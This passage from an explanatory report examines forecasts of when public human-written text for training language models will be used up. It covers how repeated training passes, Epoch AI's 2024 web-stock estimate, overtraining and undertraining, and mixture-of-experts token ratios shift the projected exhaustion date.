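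A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text at every training length they tried. The value then fell at a rate that depended on D/N, the number of tokens processed per parameter, counting repeats. Chai and Xiong define a critical number of passes, at which repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones, and fit it with

R_c ≈ 2.7(D/N)^0.24.

In Chai and Xiong's runs, the best number of passes was four or five at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Model size made almost no difference when this ratio stayed the same. On a fixed dataset, however, a larger model has less text per parameter, and the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The compute-optimal rule makes models and datasets grow together, so these results give a forecaster little reason to allow more passes just because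 the datasets of the late 2020s will be larger.

The critical number also gives a multiplier for the stock of text. If the critical number is five passes, the four repeats count half as much as new text, so the effective data is 1 + 4/2 = 3 times the unique text. For the same five passes, the 2023 formula gives 4.5, but the version without a parameter discount gives 3.2, close to Chai and Xiong's measurement. At 300 tokens per parameter, ten passes equal 5.5 times the unique text, compared with 7.8 under the 2023 formula. By this measure, a fivefold gain requires about nine passes and a model trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, which is heavy overtraining.

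This discount is compatible with the tiny differences in loss that Muennighoff and colleagues reported. By Chai and Xiong's fit, four passes at 20 tokens per parameter raise the loss by only about 0.012 bits per byte of text. But loss improves so slowly with more data that even a small increase can be equivalent to training on much less text. "Almost no difference in loss" is therefore a misleading guide for forecasters, who need to know how many tokens of new text repetition can replace.

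Chai and Xiong also examined what a developer should do with a fixed stock of text and a growing compute budget, which is the situation after the exhaustion date. In their fit, the best plan is to enlarge the model and add passes over the text together until the loss stops improving, at 5.3 passes for 0.5 billion unique tokens and 5.6 for 1 billion. After that, more compute makes the model worse. Of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. Repeating one block of text several times before moving on did much more damage than spreading the repeats across the whole run.

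The study's models were small, and the same exponents may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Still, it is the best available guide because it directly compares training on repeated data with training on fresh data. It supports about five passes for compute-optimal training and perhaps ten for heavily overtrained models, with multipliers of about 3 and 5.5 respectively. If datasets double every year, using a multiplier of 4.5 instead of 3 for five passes delays the projected exhaustion date by only about seven months.

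### Getting more out of each pass

All these limits apply to standard training methods, which researchers developed when fresh text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues looked for methods suited to scarce text and abundant compute. With only 200 million tokens, the usual approach of adding parameters and passes over the data eventually led to overfitting. The main remedy was weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps parameters from growing large. The biggest models did best with about 30 times the usual setting. With this change, models of up to 300 million parameters did best with 16 passes, and models of 600 million or 1.4 billion parameters did best with 8.

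The standard method would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match Kim and colleagues' best single model. An ensemble, which averaged the predictions of five models, raised the figure to 3.75. The standard method was already given its best number of passes over the text, so this gain comes on top of ordinary repetition. The paper's larger figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size. They found similar gains on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the gains would persist on larger ones.

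The obstacle is the amount of compute required. The best ensemble had 35 parameters for every unique token, whereas compute-optimal training uses one parameter for every 20 tokens. With 100 trillion tokens, that ratio would require five models of 700 trillion parameters each. Even with eight passes, training them would take more than 10³¹ FLOP, hundreds of times the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which the text runs out in Epoch's 2024 projection. A developer could use stronger weight decay at a more ordinary model size, but could not expect the full gain. For now, a forecaster could reasonably allow eight passes as an optimistic case, and should treat the 3.75-fold gain as a possibility for much larger compute budgets.

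Changing the type of model could allow far more repetition. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, so it has a different set to restore each time it returns to a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, July 2025) compared 100 models of each type on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. For diffusion models, up to about 100 passes were almost as good as fresh text. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes, while the best ordinary model reached 3.71 after 50.

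Using the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the team estimated R\* at about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for ordinary models. The estimate for ordinary models is twice the 2023 value, which again suggests that R\* depends on the experiment. The varied prediction tasks seem to explain much of the difference between the two types. When the team trained ordinary models to predict the same text in 16 different orders, their loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion models.

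Taken literally, an R\* of 500 would multiply the stock by up to 501 and push the exhaustion date back by about nine years if datasets doubled annually. But diffusion models learn more slowly at first and overtake ordinary ones only after a great deal of compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute needed to overtake them grows with the 2.17th power of the number of unique tokens. Their fit gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 5 × 10³² FLOP for 100 trillion, which is 10,000 times the compute of the training run that exhausts the text in Epoch's projection. The extrapolation covers a millionfold increase in data and could be badly wrong, but it does not support allowing 100 passes in a forecast for this decade. Diffusion models are a more realistic option where text is already scarce, such as in languages with little writing online.

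## The 2024 projection: about 300 trillion usable tokens, used up around 2028

In June 2024, Epoch AI replaced its first forecast with one based on the web as a whole. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text Google's search index holds, kept the share good enough for training, and multiplied it to allow for training on the same text more than once. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, compared with 11 trillion in 2022, and a median exhaustion date of 2028. In July, they published the peer-reviewed version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as a position paper, which is a paper that argues for a view.

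### From web pages to tokens

Google does not publish the size of its index, so the team inferred it from the number of results Google reports for individual words. If a word appears on half the pages in a large sample of the web and Google reports 100 billion results for it, the whole index should hold about 200 billion pages. The team repeated this calculation for 100 words, from common to rare, with RefinedWeb as the sample. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, by comparison, has about 75 billion distinct addresses.

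To turn pages into tokens, the team used Common Crawl to measure the length of an average page. Without its code and formatting, a page had about 6,100 bytes of text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the team settled on 7,000. A token takes up about 4 bytes. The raw stock is therefore

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published median is 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Both come from a simulation that repeatedly draws each input at random from its range and multiplies the draws. The median is probably higher than 440 trillion because some ranges are lopsided. Bytes per token, for example, can fall from 4 to 2 but rise only to 5, which leaves more room for high token counts than for low ones.

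The team made two adjustments to the raw stock to estimate the effective stock. Based on the 2023 filtering experiments, it judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. It then interpreted the work of Muennighoff and colleagues as showing that repeating data could multiply the stock by a maximum of 3 to 15. The team considered the upper end unrealistic because it would take a very large number of passes through the data, and typical training runs make one to four. It lowered the maximum to 5, and its web summary gives the range as 2 to 5.

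A central case with 20 percent of the text kept and a threefold gain from repetition gives

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens.

In their web summary, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion are distinct.

The stock also grows, by an estimated 0 to 10 percent a year, though the team had little direct evidence for this range. The number of internet users was rising by 2 to 4 percent a year, while studies of dead links suggested that 2 to 16 percent of web addresses stop working each year. Internet traffic had grown by 24 percent in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching, so the team treated that figure as an upper bound. An error in this range would have little effect on the projection. If the stock grew by 20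 percent a year for a decade instead of 10, it would end up about 2.4 times as large, and demand grows by that much in a single year.

As a cross-check, the team estimated how much text people produce. It calculated from large platforms' statistics that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. It then scaled this amount by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years, which gave a total of 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. This total includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web. It cannot confirm the figure of 510 trillion, which could be several times too high and still fall below that bound.

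### How fast demand grows

To project demand, the team fitted a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The median growth rate was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.4-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude. The projection starts from about 10 trillion tokens because Databricks's DBRX had used 12 trillion and Llama 3 had used 15 trillion. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra probably fit the same starting point. Their developers had not disclosed the datasets, but the models' estimated training compute of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.

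If the trend continued, datasets would pass a quadrillion tokens by the end of the decade. But compute-optimal datasets can grow 2.4-fold a year only if compute grows almost sixfold a year, and the Associated Press story by O'Brien put the actual rate at about fourfold. Developers could close the gap by training on more text per parameter, but only for a while.

The team therefore also made a projection from compute, as it did in 2022, converting Epoch's forecast of the largest training runs to tokens with D = √(20C/6). This curve stays close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens.

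Villalobos and colleagues combined the two projections by averaging their probabilities with equal weight, rather than averaging the dataset sizes. For example, if the historical trend gave a 60 percent chance that datasets would pass 300 trillion tokens by a certain year and the compute projection gave 40 percent, the combined forecast would give 50 percent. Disagreement between the projections therefore widens the final interval. The equal weights were a judgment, based on the team's view that the historical trend was simpler but hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about compute.

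### The crossing in 2028

The paper's median projection is that the largest dataset will equal the effective stock in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. By a hand calculation, growing from 10 trillion to 306 trillion tokens at the historical rate would take 3.9 years, ending around the start of 2028. The paper also projects that a training run at that point would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. At fourfold growth a year, compute would increase that much in five years, by about the end of 2028.

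The paper puts the number of tokens at the crossing at about 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) in the captions of its main figures, but at 300 trillion in an appendix and the web summary. Growth may explain part of the difference, since a stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach about 365 trillion by 2028 at 5 percent a year. The compute figure matches the larger number, because a compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens needs only 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With compute growing fourfold a year, the choice between the two numbers moves the projected date by only about five months.

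In 2022, the 90 percent intervals for high-quality text spanned about two years. The 2024 interval spans six, even though its confidence level is lower. The projection still assumes compute-optimal training, and overtraining would use up the text sooner.

### What the stock leaves out

The forecast is about public text written by people, but only the population-based estimate excludes AI-generated text by definition, because it multiplies the number of users by the amount each of them writes. The index-based estimate, which produces the headline figure, counts every page in Google's index, including those written by AI. This probably made little difference in 2024, but anyone repeating the calculation now would have to remove machine-written pages first. Otherwise, the stock of human text would appear to grow as models added text to the web. The paper discusses AI-generated data separately,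 as a possible way around a shortage.

Private text is the largest omission. In an appendix, the team estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. The team then estimated the total for all such platforms by dividing each platform's text by its share of web traffic. The results range from 580 trillion tokens (from Instagram) to 3,000 trillion (from Facebook). The same calculation for Reddit, which is public and was included as a check, gives 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion, and the team expected these estimates to be right only to within a factor of ten.

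Instant messages add a similar amount. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. The team converted this to 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year and a stock of more than a quadrillion. But they multiplied by 0.8 words per token when they should have divided. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message, which would raise the yearly total to about 260 trillion.

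Adding text from platforms and private messages to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens. The team calculated that this would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half compared with using the indexed web alone. It doubted developers would gain even that much extra time. Training on private messages would violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits, the text is probably worse than web text, and competing companies each control part of it.

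Images and video would delay the shortage by similar amounts of time. The team counted a picture as about 30 tokens of text, a compromise between an estimate of 3 and the hundreds of tokens that image software often uses. Ten years of photographs then come to about 300 trillion tokens. For video, the team counted each second as one picture. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year, so ten years of uploads should come to 300 trillion tokens. The appendix gives 100 trillion instead, and 1,350 trillion for all video after scaling up for other sites. With the stated inputs, the total for all video would be about 4,000 trillion.

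The larger figure would delay the date by about two and a half years if a second of video taught a model as much as 30 tokens of text, which the team regarded as an upper bound. If most of the useful content is in the speech, which has at most 4 or 5 tokens a second, all video is worth about 600 trillion tokens and would delay the date by less than a year. But video, unlike text, is easy to produce in bulk. The camera sensors made in 2020 alone could record far more in a year than the whole existing stock of video.

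The team also assumed that nobody would write text specifically for training. It estimated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is nearly as many tokens as the distinct usable text in the central case, but the team thought it unlikely to be economical.

### How much each input matters

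The table shows how far the exhaustion date moves when one input varies across its full range. Each row starts from the central case of 306 trillion tokens and the historical trend in dataset size. The stock stays constant in every row except the one for stock growth.

| Input | Range | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 100 billion–1.2 trillion | 2.8 years |
| Growth of datasets | 0.27–0.48 orders of magnitude a year | 2.4 years |
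| Share of text kept | 10–40% | 1.6 years |
| Gain from repetition | 2–5 times | 1.0 year |
| Bytes per token | 2–5 | 1.0 year |
| Growth of the stock | 0–10% a year | 0.5 years |
| Bytes per page | 6,100–8,200 | 0.3 years |

The size of Google's index matters most, and the evidence for it is poor. The word-count method comes from *Estimating search engine index size variability* (2016), in which van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder sent the same 28 words to Google almost every day for nearly nine years. Their estimates peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011, fell to 1.96 billion in November 2014 and were back at 45.7 billion six weeks later. Of the 24 changes Google had announced to its systems, 20 coincided with sudden jumps in the estimates. The estimates showed no steady growth, and van den Bosch and colleagues advised researchers to use search engines' result counts "with great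 caution".

Epoch's interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages reflects how much the estimates based on the 100 words varied. It does not account for errors in Google's counts that affect all the words at once, the problem revealed by the nine-year record. Epoch took the counts from Google's interface for programmers, where they were about twice as high as on the ordinary results page. Using the lower counts would have made the projected date about nine months earlier.

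Using the same method, *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (de Kunder, 2025), a website that published daily figures, estimated that the indexed web had at least 3.98 billion pages on 15 January 2025. After that date, the site could no longer get data from Google. Its estimate is about a sixtieth of Epoch's, but it cannot be close to the true size of the web, because Common Crawl alone had collected 75 billion addresses.

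Common Crawl, the main public archive, provides a firmer lower limit on the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that it holds 130 trillion raw tokens. With the same adjustments as in the central case, this gives an effective stock of 78 trillion, which demand would reach in 2026. The 2028 date depends on developers collecting several times as much text as Common Crawl contains.

Court testimony also provides some evidence about the size of Google's index. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), from the American government's antitrust case against Google, records a government lawyer asking Pandurang Nayak, the company's vice president for search, whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak did not know the specific number "but maybe", and agreed that the index had shrunk for a time. If 400 billion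 is right, the simple multiplication gives an effective stock of about 420 trillion tokens in the central case, and the projected date is only a few months later. Epoch's figure therefore looks reasonable, although Nayak's answer falls well short of confirmation.

Nayak also testified that a bigger index is not necessarily better, because it might fill up with junk. Google chooses which pages to keep, so the index may stay the same size while the web grows. This selection also removes some of the junk before the forecaster applies a quality filter. Epoch took its range of 10 to 40 percent from experiments on Common Crawl, so the range may be too harsh for pages that Google has already selected.

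Duplicate pages could make the stock estimate too high. The usable share of 10 to 40 percent applies to deduplicated text, but the 510 trillion tokens include every indexed page. An older study cited by van den Bosch and colleagues found that about a third of web pages were duplicates. If that holds for Google's index, the effective stock is a third smaller and runs out about half a year earlier.

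Even with better measurements of duplicates, forecasters would have no agreed standard of quality. Under the team's working definition, the usable share depends on which tests the model has to pass and what other text is available. A developer with plenty of text can keep only the best tenth, but one who has run out may do better to train on the next tenth than to repeat the first. The usable share would then rise as text became scarce, which a fixed percentage cannot represent. The experiments behind the range also used mostly English text. English makes up only about 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, and nobody had shown that the usable share was the same for pages in other languages.

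The cap of 5 on repetition is also a judgment, but it affects the date less. Using the full fivefold gain in the central case instead of a threefold one would add about seven months. For compute-optimal training, Chai and Xiong's later measurements support the lower number, though Yan and colleagues' work leaves open a higher limit for very large datasets.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, by contrast, suggests that the gain from repeating text may shrink as compute grows. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. The paper instead recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which achieved a better perplexity (17.73, against 19.34 for the smaller model). Following that advice gets more from the text by enlarging the model, but the multiplier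 on the stock is then below 3.

Repetition also uses more compute than Epoch's formula accounts for. Five passes over 102 trillion tokens mean processing 510 trillion, though the benefit is only that of 306 trillion fresh tokens. For a model of the same size, training therefore takes two thirds more compute than a single pass over the equivalent fresh text. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would need about four more months to reach that amount.

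## How overtraining and undertraining change the date

A forecast based on compute has to assume how many tokens developers use per parameter. With k standing for that ratio, the formula D = √(kC/6) rearranges to give the compute at which a single run uses D tokens:

C = 6D²/k.

At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training on 300 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Two appendices to the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues examine higher and lower ratios. Overtraining, which uses a higher ratio, exhausts the text with less compute and therefore sooner. Undertraining, as the team modelled it, begins only after the text has run out, so it doesn't change the date, but it does change how much the date matters.

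### Why a developer would overtrain

Appendix F describes a company that trains a model and then sells the tokens it generates. The company chooses the model size N, the dataset size D and a price per token P to maximize its profit,

I(P − 2N) − 6ND,

where I is the number of tokens that customers buy. The margin on each token, P − 2N, is the price, measured in units of compute, less the cost of generating the token. Training costs 6ND. The two costs together have to fit a fixed compute budget, 6ND + 2NI = C₀, and the model ignores the cost of gathering data.

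Demand depends on quality and price:

I = I₀ · L^(−r) · P^(−h).

L is the reducible loss, A/N^α + B/D^β, which excludes the loss that no model can remove. r measures how strongly customers respond to a better model. If r is 7, a 10 percent fall in reducible loss roughly doubles the number of tokens sold. h measures how strongly customers respond to price. If h is 1, they spend the same total whatever the price. If h is 2, halving the price quadruples the number of tokens sold and doubles revenue.

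A high h favors small models. Ignoring the budget limit, the most profitable price is h/(h − 1) times the cost of running the model, which is eleven times the cost when h is 1.1 but only twice the cost when h is 2. Halving the model's size at the same quality would raise profit before training costs by 7 percent when h is 1.1 but double it when h is 2, because running costs are then a larger share of the price. A high r also favors small models, because more demand makes running costs a larger part of the total cost.

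The team solved the problem for three pairs of values:

| r | h | Most profitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | Close to compute-optimal |
| 7 | 2 | About 5x overtraining |
| 10 | 2.4 | Overtraining that rises with compute, about 100x at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Villalobos and colleagues based r and h on theoretical arguments, not sales data. They assumed h is above 1 because people usually spend less on a good when its price rises. They assumed r is at least about 7 because reducible loss falls with roughly the 0.15th power of training compute, and a company that spends ten times as much on training needs ten times the demand to justify it. That exponent matches Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, which the appendix uses elsewhere, give an exponent of 0.18 and a threshold for r of about 5.6. The three policies are therefore illustrations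 of what developers might do, though Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable choice.

Later work gives developers another reason to overtrain. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models that attempt each problem several times. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The compute needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model once can run a 7-billion-parameter model ten times. If the small model succeeds 20 percent of the time, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

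Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The best models were much smaller, and trained on far more tokens per parameter, than the Chinchilla rule implies. They then trained heavily overtrained models, which did better than compute-optimal ones with the same budgets for running them. The models were tiny by current standards, and the test tasks were simple. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a customer only if something, such as a test that runs the code, can pick out the right attempt.

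### How far overtraining moves the date

At fixed compute, the text needed grows only with the square root of k, so hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much text and fivefold overtraining takes about 2.2 times as much. The table applies C = 6D²/k to a stock of 300 trillion tokens and assumes that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Change in date |
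|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | – |
| 5x | 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 years earlier |
| 100x | 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 years earlier |

These shifts agree with the published scenarios. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use all the text by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. Both dates come from the compute-based projection alone, which gives dates from 2025 to 2030 across the three policies. The 2028 headline date also draws on the historical trend in dataset sizes, which already reflects any overtraining by developers, so the comparison with it is approximate.

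The team kept the assumption of compute-optimal training in its headline forecast for two reasons. It was mainly interested in the most capable models, and overtraining gives up some capability. Developers also tended to overtrain their smaller models most. Meta trained Llama 3-8B at nearly 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and Llama 3-70B at about ten times. Epoch AI's table of training runs lists the much larger Llama 3.1-405B at 38.5 tokens per parameter, less than twice the compute-optimal ratio.

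With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the loss formula suggests that fivefold overtraining at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP raises the reducible loss by about 6 percent, and that a compute-optimal run could match that loss with 28 percent less compute. With hundredfold overtraining, a compute-optimal run could match the loss with about 85 percent less. A developer might accept that much waste on a cheap model that many people will use, but would be unlikely to accept it on its most expensive run yet. The fivefold scenario, which gives 2027, was therefore the more plausible one for the largest models.

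### What undertraining can add after the text runs out

Appendix G covers the opposite case. The dataset stays at 300 trillion tokens, and the developer spends each increase in compute on more parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data gives the reducible loss as

L = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With 300 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.0106. A compute-optimal model of 15 trillion parameters makes the first term 0.0126, so the reducible loss is 0.0232. Adding parameters shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the reducible loss cannot fall below 0.0106 with this much data.

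Removing the parameter penalty entirely thus cuts the reducible loss by a factor of about 2.2. If text were unlimited, a developer could get the same improvement by enlarging the model and the dataset together along the compute-optimal path. The reducible loss would then fall with the 0.178th power of compute, since αβ/(α + β) = 0.178, so the same cut would take 2.2^(1/0.178), or about 80, times the compute. The appendix's estimate that undertraining is equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling comes from this calculation. The result hardly depends on the size of the text stock, because the two penalties shrink at nearly the same rate along the compute-optimal path.

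The next table shows how the gain builds up. The last column gives the increase in compute that would produce the same loss if text were unlimited.

| Increase in compute | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Reducible loss | Equivalent compute-optimal increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 trillion | 20 | 0.0232 | – |
| 10x | 150 trillion | 2 | 0.0162 | 7x |
| 100x | 1,500 trillion | 0.2 | 0.0131 | 25x |
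| 1,000x | 15,000 trillion | 0.02 | 0.0117 | 46x |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.0106 | About 80x |

With undertraining, the first tenfold increase in compute loses little compared with ordinary scaling, but the third adds less than a doubling. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that undertraining would use 100 to 1,000 times more compute and sustain progress, at a declining rate, for another three to six years before the final plateau. At fourfold growth a year, compute increases a hundredfold in 3.3 years and a thousandfold in five. Three to six years from 2028 would put the plateau between about 2031 and 2034.

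A developer who started undertraining before the text ran out would postpone the exhaustion date, but the appendix does not model this.

### How reliable the plateau is

The calculation applies the loss formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it. The largest Chinchilla test model had 16 billion parameters, and the model in the table's hundredfold row is almost 100,000 times larger. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, the standard error on E, the constant part of the loss, is 0.03, which is more than the entire reducible loss at this scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts worse the further it is extrapolated in compute. One reason may be that the formula treats the two penalties as independent. In one set of tests in *Skaling* (2026), a formula in which they interact had about a third of the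 error when extrapolated to larger models.

The formula also fits badly where data is scarcest relative to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because some had losses up to 70 percent higher than those of models trained with similar compute. Including them raises the exponent on data from 0.366 to 0.452. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives a similar refit, with an exponent of 0.459. Its constants put the floor at about 0.003, which would make undertraining worth about three orders of magnitude. But the five excluded runs suggest that severe undertraining can work much worse than the formula predicts.

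Kim and colleagues tested undertraining directly, on 200 million tokens. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, which the formula says cannot happen. With stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily again and followed

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. This confirms that there is a plateau, but a model approaches it much faster than in Appendix G. Doubling N halves the remaining gap, whereas under the Chinchilla exponent it closes only about a fifth of it. Developers might therefore get most of the benefit of undertraining with less extra compute, and reach the plateau earlier.

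The plateau also depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues lowered it from 3.43 to 3.34 by averaging the predictions of many 300-million-parameter models, and to 3.27 by also adjusting the settings for groups of models. Running such a group takes a lot of compute, as does running any very large model, but the team trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83 percent of the gain. The experiments used about a millionth of the data in Appendix G, so they are better evidence that the plateau can move than of how far it can move.

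Repeated text, by contrast, probably leads the appendix to overstate the gain from undertraining. Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the gain from repeating them should shrink as the developer adds parameters. If that gain disappeared, the floor would rise to 0.0157, and undertraining would be equivalent to only about a ninefold increase in compute. The true figure probably lies between that and the appendix's two orders of magnitude, unless training methods improve.

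### Tokens per parameter in released models

Since 2022, developers have trained models on steadily more text per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year, and models released by August 2025 had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. If compute grows fourfold a year and the ratio 3.1-fold, datasets grow by √(4 × 3.1), or about 3.5-fold, a year. This is close to the 3.7-fold growth that Epoch AI reports for language datasets, and well above the doubling that compute-optimal training would produce.

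The table shows some of the models behind the trend.

| Model | Date | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 19 | 19 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 367 | 2,353 |
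| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 438 | 438 |

The Llama 4 Scout figures combine the 17 billion active and 109 billion total parameters in Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* with a reported dataset of 40 trillion tokens. The other figures come from Epoch AI's table of training runs.

The two columns differ only for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 is overtrained twentyfold when measured by its active parameters, but almost exactly compute-optimal when measured by its total parameters. Epoch AI counts active parameters in its trend, while Tramel divides by total parameters in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of open models last updated in February 2026.

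An exhaustion forecast should count only active parameters, because only they enter C = 6ND. A developer that trains at 400 tokens per active parameter uses √20, or about 4.5, times as much text as the standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies for the same compute. This moves the compute-based date 2.2 years earlier. Whether the model counts as overtrained doesn't change that date and matters only for judging how much performance the developer gives up.

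Models released in 2026 are larger but still activate only a small share of their parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or 3.1 percent, are active, down from 5.5 percent in DeepSeek-V3. The share rose for Kimi, from 3.2 percent in *Kimi K2* (2025) to 3.7 percent in Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. At 20 tokens per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 2 trillion tokens if only active parameters are counted and 56 trillion if all are.

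### Whether the best ratio is still 20

The standard ratio of tokens to parameters was uncertain even for ordinary models. The original Chinchilla constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40 at 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The compute-based date shifts by about 1.7 years across that range.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to need more text per active parameter. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted a loss formula that includes the number of experts, the sub-networks the model chooses among. In their fit, the best ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP has 5.7 tokens per parameter, while the best model with 32 experts has 37 per active parameter, 6.5 times as many. At 10²² FLOP, it has only 2.4 times as many.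 If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, it would vanish just before 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the size of the largest current runs. Their tokens-per-parameter ratios for ordinary models are also far below 20, so the comparison between model types is more useful than the absolute numbers.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) supports a rule based on total parameters, at least for reasoning. Accuracy peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter and was lower on either side, although active parameters also mattered. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are close to the best ratio. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, found that the best share of parameters to activate gets smaller as models grow. If developers keep 20 tokens per total parameter while activating a smaller share, tokens per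 active parameter will keep rising.

Vladimir Nesov worked out what this means for the date in *Slowdown After 2028*, a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov started from 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta had measured as optimal for its own data at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov then multiplied this by six, a factor based on a January 2025 study, for models that activate one parameter in 32. At the resulting 240 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion.

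A ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter puts the compute-based date about 1.8 years earlier than a ratio of 20 does, while a ratio of 40 puts it half a year earlier. The sixfold multiplier is the weaker part of the estimate, because Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the difference shrinks as compute grows. But DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 already exceed a ratio of 240. Developers' practice is better evidence of future demand than a fitted optimum, and it implies an earlier date than compute-optimal training does.

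## Which assumptions moved the projected date

Filtering, repetition and overtraining all affect the exhaustion date, but forecasters measure filtering as the share of text kept, repetition as the number of passes, and overtraining as the ratio of tokens to parameters. To compare them, we can convert each one into a multiple of the stock, and then into years. We can use the same conversion to explain most of the projected date's move from 2024 to 2028, and to estimate roughly where the date would be if Epoch had counted synthetic data.

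### From multiples to years

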